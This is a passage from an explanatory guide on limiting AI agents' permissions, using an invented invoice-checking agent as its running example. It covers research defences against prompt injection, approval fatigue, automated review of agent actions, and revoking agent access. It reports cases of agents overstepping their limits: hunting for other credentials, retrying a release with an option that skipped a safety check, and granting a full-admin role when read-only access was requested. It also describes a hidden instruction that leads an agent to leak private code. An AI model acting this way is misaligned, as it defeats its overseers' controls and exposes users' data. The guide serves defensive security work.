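Much of the protection came from the first policy. When that policy stayed fixed for the whole task, attackers succeeded in 2.5% of AgentDojo attempts. Allowing policy updates reduced this to 1.0%, even with automatic approval, because updates can also narrow the agent's access. Rejecting every update that widened access lowered the rate slightly further. The rate was 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and each request to widen it, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer understood security well and would, for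 example, never approve payments to unrestricted recipients.

The AgentDojo results provide little evidence about limits on reading, because the standing policy in those tests let the agent use all non-sensitive tools that only read data. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that only steered the agent towards a particular hotel. GPT-4o was unusually easy to attack compared with later models. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in only 6.8% of attempts without Progent and 0.5% with it. The proportional reduction was still large, but a company that uses a stronger model has fewer successful attacks to prevent.

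Progent also allowed more legitimate work and blocked more attacks than a simpler defence in which a model picks the necessary tools at the start and removes the rest. The simpler defence ignores the arguments passed to each tool, so it must either remove the email tool or let the agent send email to anyone.

Only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval, which suggests a modest burden on users. The extra model requests may matter more for a large job. Progent queries a model after each tool call to check whether the policy might need to change. If the invoice agent makes two calls for each of 3,000 invoices, that adds 6,000 model requests a night, plus any that write new policies, while the fixed template needs none.

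### MiniScope and AgenTRIM

MiniScope, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues described in 2025, starts from the permissions that online services already offer. OAuth scopes often form a hierarchy in which a broad scope includes several narrower ones. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that MiniScope orders scopes by these relationships, then picks the scopes for a task with an integer program, a calculation that finds the combination of yes-or-no choices with the lowest total score.

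In a simple version of such a calculation, each scope s has a cost c, which is higher for more powerful scopes, and a value x, which is 1 if the system grants it and 0 if not. The program finds the smallest total of

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

for which the granted scopes cover every operation the task needs. Suppose the accounting system offers a scope for reading purchase orders at a cost of 1, one for creating flags at a cost of 2, and one for full finance access at a cost of 9. The broad scope would cover both operations, but the two narrow ones cost only 3 in total, so the program chooses them.

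A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. For example, the accounting system might have no scope for purchase orders alone, but one scope that covers orders and suppliers' contact details and another that covers orders and delivery notes. Either would let the agent do its job, and neither contains the other. The agent then gets whichever scope is rated less sensitive, so someone has to judge whether contact details or delivery notes are more sensitive. *Incomparable Minima* points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its best answer is unique.

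AgenTRIM, by Betser, Giloni and colleagues (2026), changes which tools the agent can use as a task proceeds. According to Surapani and colleagues, it works out and verifies what each tool does before deployment, then filters the available tools at every step of the task and checks calls against the current state of the work. The invoice agent might have only the scan reader at first, then the lookup tool, and finally the flag tool. The filter has to detect when a step has ended, or the agent may lose a tool it still needs. Betser and colleagues evaluated AgenTRIM on AgentDojo's attacks.

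A company choosing between such systems needs more than their attack figures, because a system that blocked every call would have a perfect attack score. Surapani and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate these systems. They want tests to include wrongly refused calls, delays, the burden on users, compatibility with existing identity systems and the quality of the audit record.

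### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving an agent a small baseline of permissions and letting it add others temporarily, within an outer limit set by its owner. Each added permission expires, and holding it uses up a budget that refills slowly. The agent can see how much of the budget a permission uses and can give the permission up early. Progent, MiniScope and AgenTRIM also limit what an agent may do, but none of them draws down a budget while the agent holds access it isn't using.

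The cost of a permission depends partly on its power, which might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. It also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The example in the paper uses Meta's Rule of Two, so the agent may never combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. If φ is the fraction of these three properties that the agent already has, the system multiplies the cost by

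1 / (1 − φ).

An agent with one property pays 1.5 times the basic rate, and one with two pays 3 times. The system refuses any request that would add the third. Each recent request also raises the price of the next, so a burst of requests becomes expensive.

In a worked example, a coding agent has to fix a fault in a public project. It borrows read access for six minutes to find the cause, at 1.5 units a minute. It then adds write access for another six minutes, bringing the combined rate to 14 units a minute, and returns both. The job costs 93 units. Borrowing read and write access for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240.

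Later, the agent reads a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gets temporary access to eight private projects but doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth. About ten minutes later, its budget runs out and the system withdraws access to all eight. The agent also asks for permission to post to a public project, but the system refuses because the agent has already read both untrusted text and private code. The system refuses again after withdrawing access to the private projects, since the agent may still have their contents in its working text.

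Parkinson and colleagues produced the example with a short simulation, using numbers chosen to illustrate the idea, so it is not evidence that the scheme works. The same three researchers and Mauro Vallati tested one part of the scheme when they reran ToolPrivBench. They showed models the cost of each tool, but didn't include a budget or loans. Showing costs alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. A budget would force an agent to stop at some point, but it can't prevent quick damage, because an agent can leak a file in seconds, long before its loan expires.

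The invoice agent's job requires all three properties of the forbidden combination, so the system would refuse even its first flag. Parkinson and colleagues suggest either having the owner approve an exception for each use or having a trusted step clean the information and pass it to a separate session. The company could have the agent output only an invoice number and one of the six reason codes, and let an ordinary program check these and create the flag.

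### Ambiguous and manipulated requests

Progent and CapScope both set their first limits before the agent reads outside text, which protects those limits from instructions hidden in, say, an invoice. This doesn't help if the request itself is vague or hostile.

Suppose the finance manager types "sort out last night's problem invoices" into the chat tool. She may want the agent to explain each mismatch or to correct the purchase orders. A model that sets the agent's permissions for this request might let it change purchase orders, because that is one way to sort out a mismatch. The agent could then change them without asking an approver for wider access. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous tasks can lead to policies that are too broad.

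A manipulated request is worse. In Anthropic's February exercise, the agent's own user asked it to send out cloud credentials, so a model setting limits based on that request would probably have allowed the upload. Surapani and colleagues see the same danger in PAuth, which derives limits from parts of a request written in ordinary language.

Progent's tests do not measure this danger, because they assume that the user's request is harmless and that attackers can change only what the agent reads. Under that assumption, the evidence is fairly good. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack meant to make the model write a broader policy, approved every change automatically, and found that the attacks succeeded only slightly more often. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) nevertheless warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent to relax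 its own rules, and that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. The solver prevents such a change without approval, but an approver may still make a mistake, and the solver cannot detect that the first policy was too broad.

The administrator can reduce the risk by writing an outer limit that no request can change. For the invoice agent, this limit would forbid changes to purchase orders, payments and bank details. Even if a model misread the finance manager's request, the agent would not get permission to make those changes.

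Progent supports such standing rules. It checks them first and consults the task's policy only if no standing rule allows or forbids the request. If a standing rule allows the agent to read all purchase orders, Progent never applies the task's narrower rule about supplier 88. The standing policy should therefore consist mostly of rules that forbid operations, and it should allow only operations that are acceptable in every task.

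A general assistant needs a much wider outer limit, so its protection depends mostly on the limits that a model writes for each request, and a mistake in those can expose much more. For a fixed job such as checking invoices, having a person write the limits once is safer than having a model work them out every night.

### Checking an earlier approval again

Limits set for a task stop being useful when the task ends. In the support-ticket scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over the scheduler and exploits an approval the agent received at start-up.

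In a hypothetical case, a customer opens a ticket at 9:00 to correct her delivery address, and the system allows the agent to use her account. The agent corrects the address, and the ticket closes at 9:20. At 11:00, the compromised scheduler asks the agent to reset the same customer's password. A system that relies only on the earlier permission to use the account would allow the reset. A fresh check would find three reasons to refuse, each sufficient on its own: the ticket had closed, the request came from the scheduler and not the customer, and nobody had asked for a new password.

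However, the fresh check has to take those facts into account. If it only tests whether the agent's permissions include resetting passwords, which they do, it will give the same result at 11:00 as at 9:00. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and keeping to least privilege over the whole life of a grant. A system can authorise every call correctly while the agent keeps permissions from a task that ended hours ago.

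The company therefore needs to tie the grant to the ticket and end it when the ticket closes. Progent does not do this automatically within a session, so any wider access that someone approves stays in place until a later update narrows it. The loans in elastic least privilege expire even if the agent never returns them, and the tokens described earlier can also expire on their own if they are given a ten-minute lifetime.

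Ending an agent's access does not remove what the agent has already read, so the program that runs it should also clear the agent's context and start each ticket with only the material needed for that ticket.

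## Handling requests for more access, reviews and removal

An agent will sometimes need more access than it has, because its task has grown or because somebody set a limit too low. The administrator then has to decide whether to grant the extra access, for how long, and how to revoke it.

### The life of a grant

A grant is a decision to give an agent a permission or a larger quota. The administrator should keep a record of each grant from the first request until its removal. In an invented example, the accounts team wants the invoice agent to read credit notes, because without them it flags correct invoices.

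| Step | Evidence to ask for | Credit-note example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Jobs that failed or needed a person | Five flags in the past year that a clerk cleared with a credit note |
| Named owner | A person who accepts responsibility for the access | The accounts manager |
| Purpose | A sentence that lets a stranger judge whether a use was proper | "To explain invoices that are lower than their purchase orders" |
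| Approval | What else the permission would allow, and whether a narrower one would do | Read access to credit notes, but not to the folder of supplier letters |
| Trial | Results on old cases with known answers | The agent handles the five old invoices correctly |
| Expansion | The trial's results, including any unexpected or refused calls | From one supplier's credit notes to everyone's |
| Review | A log of use, and the owner's word that the purpose still exists | Once a year, because the agent rarely needs the notes |
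| Expiry | A date when access ends unless the owner renews it | One year after approval |
| Removal | A test request that fails | The agent can no longer open a credit note |

The owner and the approver should be different people. The accounts manager knows whether the work is useful, but she will probably favour anything that speeds it up. The administrator has to ask what else the permission would allow. Silverlock calls for the approval of a high-risk action to specify a fixed resource, scope and lifetime, which makes it harder to treat the approval later as covering more.

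An expiry date on an agent's access is safer than a reminder to review it, because the agent keeps its access if everyone forgets the review. The owner soon finds out when access expires, but that could happen on a night when the agent needs the permission, so the owner should get a warning a few weeks ahead.

### Why an agent may ask for access but not grant it

Permissions limit the harm an agent can do when its judgement fails. If the agent can change its own permissions, the same failure can remove those limits, for example when a hidden instruction misleads the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own permissions, log every change to an agent's identity or privileges, and audit those logs regularly.

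An agent can also get around a limit without changing its permissions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's internal incident log. One agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Another agent tried to release software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that skipped the check.

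Some agents set up access for others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated reviewer caught the mismatch. An agent can prepare a change like this, but a person or a fixed rule should compare it with the original request before it takes effect.

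Letting an agent ask for more access or give some up carries little danger. Parkinson and colleagues propose an elastic scheme in which an owner may add a permission to an agent's baseline if the agent keeps borrowing it for good reason. In Silverlock's design, an approved change applies only to future tasks, so nothing the agent reads during a task can get it more access before the task ends.

### A month-end request

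At month end, the example company receives 6,000 invoices instead of 3,000. Shortly after 3:30 a.m., the invoice agent fills its 6 GB workspace and stops. It leaves a request for 50 GB of disk, and for open web access to fetch a tariff sheet linked in an invoice.

The number of invoices has doubled, so the agent has twelve batches of 500 to process instead of six. Each batch still needs 3 GB, half the quota, so a full workspace probably contains files from earlier batches.

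Suppose the clean-up leaves 0.5 GB behind after each batch. On an ordinary night, the sixth batch brings the total to 5.5 GB and the job finishes, so the fault goes unnoticed. At month end, the seventh batch just fits at 6 GB. The eighth starts with 3.5 GB already in use and runs out of room five-sixths of the way through.

The administrator can check for leftover files by listing the workspace's files by batch. If the system has already deleted the workspace, the administrator can instead check a record of disk use after each batch, since use should fall almost to zero each time. If files are left over, the remedy is to delete them, fix the clean-up and restart from the eighth batch with the same 6 GB.

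If the workspace held only the current batch, the scans may have grown, perhaps because suppliers have started sending them at a higher resolution. The administrator should then set a new quota based on the new peak. The new quota is unlikely to be 50 GB, because even an agent that never deleted anything would use only 36 GB for twelve ordinary batches.

The month-end job does exceed two limits that the agent didn't mention. Processing twice as many invoices takes about four hours, so the run would last until 5 a.m., but the agent's network rules and token expire at 4 a.m. The encoded scans would total 16 GB, but the agent may send the model provider only 12 GB a night. Either limit would stop the job after about 4,500 invoices. The administrator should check the whole job against its limits, because the agent's request covers only the problems it has already met.

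The web request needs a different answer because the link came from an invoice and can't be trusted. A clerk can fetch the sheet in the morning from the haulier's website, using the address in the company's own supplier records. Or the administrator can check the host against those records and give the agent download-only access to it for one hour. Checking the host takes about as long as fetching the sheet, so granting access makes sense only if the agent needs several documents from that host.

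| Resource | Agent's request | What the administrator finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 50 GB | Leftover files, and a peak need that is still 3 GB | Keep 6 GB and repair the clean-up |
| Web | Open access | One sheet, linked in untrusted text | A clerk fetches it |
| Hours | None | The run needs until about 5 a.m. | Extend the rules and token to 6 a.m. on month-end nights |
| Data sent to the model provider | None | 16 GB expected | Raise the limit to 24 GB on month-end nights |

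Staff can leave these decisions until morning instead of getting up at 3:30 a.m. The agent has saved a list of the invoices it has finished, so they can run the rest then.

IT staff base access decisions on file lists, traffic records and supplier records, and treat the agent's own explanation as at most a clue. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. An agent could persuade a busy administrator in the same way with a fluent request.

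### What the 93% approval rate shows

The administrator in this example has a morning to consider one request, but someone using a coding agent may have to answer dozens a day. Anthropic warns that so many requests lead to approval fatigue, a gradual loss of attention. Its users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

An approval rate alone can't show whether people are paying attention. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A user who judged every request perfectly would approve 99% of them, and one who never read any would approve 100%. Rejections are hard to interpret too, since a user may reject a harmless command because she prefers another way of doing the job.

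Measuring how closely people check permission requests requires planting dangerous ones and counting how many they catch. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers missed the command even early on. Some of them may not have understood it. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

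The study is therefore much better evidence of inattention than the 93% figure, but only for people answering frequent prompts about single commands. It is weak evidence about an administrator who gets two access requests a week. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People seem to engage more with a whole plan, although many of those rejections were probably about how to do the work rather than safety.

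### Which actions should a person approve?

A company can have a person approve every action or only the risky ones, or it can have software review the actions. In Anthropic's auto mode, a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions in two stages, using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A fast first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. A slower second check of the blocked actions cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but raised the share of missed cases to 17%.

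| Method | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 86% in the tester study | Not reported |
| A person approves only risky actions | Not measured | Not measured |
| Automated review | 11% in the tester study, 17% of 52 real cases, 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |

All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30% if the cases were a random sample. Some actions skip the reviewer, including reading files and editing files in the project's own folder.

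Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with artificial examples, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. In another outside evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts at prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the reviewer accounts for little of that result.

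In the tester study, the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. Adding the testers to the automated review would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. On this evidence, having a person answer every prompt adds almost no protection beyond the automated review.

A person could help with the kind of mistake the reviewer makes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might tell an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do it. Only the user knows whether she meant to allow that. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

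If an agent needs approval only for risky actions, someone has to decide in advance which actions those are, and any action not on the list goes ahead without review. The Australian Signals Directorate wants system designers or operators, not the agent, to make this decision. Otherwise an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask about it. No published error rate supports reviewing only risky actions, but it focuses people's attention where a mistake would do the most harm and gives them less reason to switch off approval prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

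Automated review suits varied work such as coding better than repetitive work. Suppose the invoice agent makes 6,000 tool calls a night and the reviewer checks them all, wrongly blocking 0.4%, or 24 harmless calls. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent after 20 blocks in a session and ends the run if no user is present, so the agent would often fail to finish. The fixed policy for each invoice avoids this, and the company can require human approval only for changes to that policy.

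Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and cannot audit every action.

### Phased deployment

Staff can apply the trial and expansion steps to a whole agent as well as to a single permission. In phased deployment, an agent starts with little access and gets more as staff learn how it behaves. The invoice agent might spend ten working nights on old invoices with known answers, ten on live invoices with its reports going to a test folder, and ten sending flags to one clerk. After that, it would send flags to the whole team.

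A trial like this is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. Ten nights of old invoices make 30,000 checks, so a mistake that affects one invoice in 1,000 would appear about 30 times. But if the agent deletes the wrong files in 1 run out of 5,000, there is only a 0.6% chance of seeing this in 30 runs, so a clean trial is weak evidence that it is safe to let the agent delete files. Granting access in phases helps mainly because set-up faults, such as a wrong folder name or a badly worded task, tend to appear early, when the agent can do little harm.

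A trial delays the savings from an agent. Suppose, using invented figures, that the finished agent saves £200 of clerks' time each working day, so a six-week trial gives up as much as £6,000. If there is a 2% chance of a set-up fault that the trial would catch and that would otherwise cost £400,000, the trial avoids an expected loss of £8,000 and is worth running. If the worst such fault would cost £20,000, the expected loss is only £400, and a few nights of testing would be enough. A real company would have to guess the probability of a fault.

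The company may have to repeat part of the trial later. The Australian Signals Directorate wants evaluations to cover changes in an agent's tools, model and access to resources. If the vendor replaces the model behind the invoice agent, the old results describe a different system, so the company should test the agent on the old invoices again for a few nights. The agencies also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, so that it doesn't keep its full access until someone reads the log.

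### Finding unused permissions

To find permissions that an agent may not need, a reviewer compares what it is allowed to do with what the log shows it did over some period, then asks the owner about the unused permissions. The log has to record each operation and resource. If it records only that the agent used the "accounts clerk" role, every permission in the role will look used.

The two lists can differ greatly. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of several cloud services, which found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents.

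But an unused permission can still be necessary. If the agent needs credit notes on one run in 50, there is a 55% chance that it won't open any in 30 runs. The chance is 16% for 90 runs and 0.6% for 250, which is a year of working nights. Monthly reviewers would therefore often recommend removing a permission that the agent needs. A quarterly review would miss the use of a permission needed only at year end, unless it covered that quarter. Silverlock warns that an unused permission may cover a rare recovery path, in which case nobody would discover that removing it was a mistake until something else had gone wrong.

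The recorded purpose helps here, because the reviewer can see from it that a permission exists for year-end work or recovery. If the owner isn't sure, the administrator can suspend the permission for a while before deleting it, so that staff can restore it in minutes. Just-in-time access also suits rare but predictable needs. Administrators don't need such caution when removing permission to change suppliers' bank details.

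An agent may also use a permission it doesn't need. In the ToolPrivBench experiments, agents often chose a powerful tool when a narrower one would have worked. A log of those runs would make the powerful tool look essential. So the reviewer should ask whether the agent could have done the job another way, at least for the permissions that could cause the most harm.

If the log shows 40 refused attempts to reach a website, the agent may need that site, or instructions hidden in 40 invoices may have caused the attempts. Silverlock points out that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. He would propose wider access only if the refusals coincide with failed work, the change fits the task's definition, and the resource's owner supports it. A policy owner then decides whether to approve it.

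### Removing access

In a survey published in September by Delinea (2026), which sells access-control products, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's or agent's access when a session ended. According to Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?*, the survey covered 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 employees outside IT in eight countries, all at companies with at least 500 people.

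Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that some organisations remove agents' access on a schedule, some wait for an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tools.

When an AI tool or agent last went beyond its intended scope, only 19% of organisations surveyed detected it as it happened, and many reported taking a day or longer. The true share of cases caught immediately is probably lower, because organisations can't report cases they never noticed.

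Delinea's headline claim, that 87% of organisations saw an AI tool go beyond its scope in the past year, is less well supported. Clubic's account indicates that about three-quarters of those cases were confirmed, which would be around 65% of organisations. Mascellino (2026) reports 65% from another survey in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, and a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey for Zenity, another security vendor, found 53%. The surveys asked different questions, so the differences in their results may have little to do with how agents behave.

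An administrator can't remove access that nobody recorded. In Delinea's survey, only 36% of IT respondents could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. Thirty-four percent said that a business team without oversight or an employee without formal approval had made the most recent grant, and 76% of employees admitted to bypassing approval at some point. Slow approvals probably make this worse, which is another reason to keep trials short for agents that can do little harm.

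Even when the administrator knows about a credential, revoking it may not end the agent's work. A database often checks a credential only when a program connects, then accepts requests for as long as the connection stays open. Suppose the invoice agent connects at 1 a.m. and the administrator revokes its credential at 1:30. If the connection stays open until the run ends at 3 a.m., the agent can process another 2,250 invoices. A system that stores earlier approvals may also keep accepting them, and a sub-agent may hold its own token.

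The administrator should therefore disable the agent's identity first, so that it can't obtain new tokens or open new connections. They should then stop the agent and any sub-agents or background scripts it started, close its open connections, and clear any stored approvals. Silverlock's design is similarly strict when it narrows a running task's access, and keeps the sensitive data blocked if any enforcement point fails to confirm the change.

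In a survey by the SANS Institute (2026), which trains security staff, 68% of organisations detected attacks on identities within 24 hours, but only 55% contained them in that time. The survey also found that 92% did not replace the credentials of programs and other non-human accounts every 90 days. A forgotten copy of an agent's key may therefore keep working long after staff remove the agent.

Once the agent has stopped, the administrator should try its old credential against each system it used, including the invoice store, the accounting system and the model provider. If any of them accepts it, the removal isn't finished.
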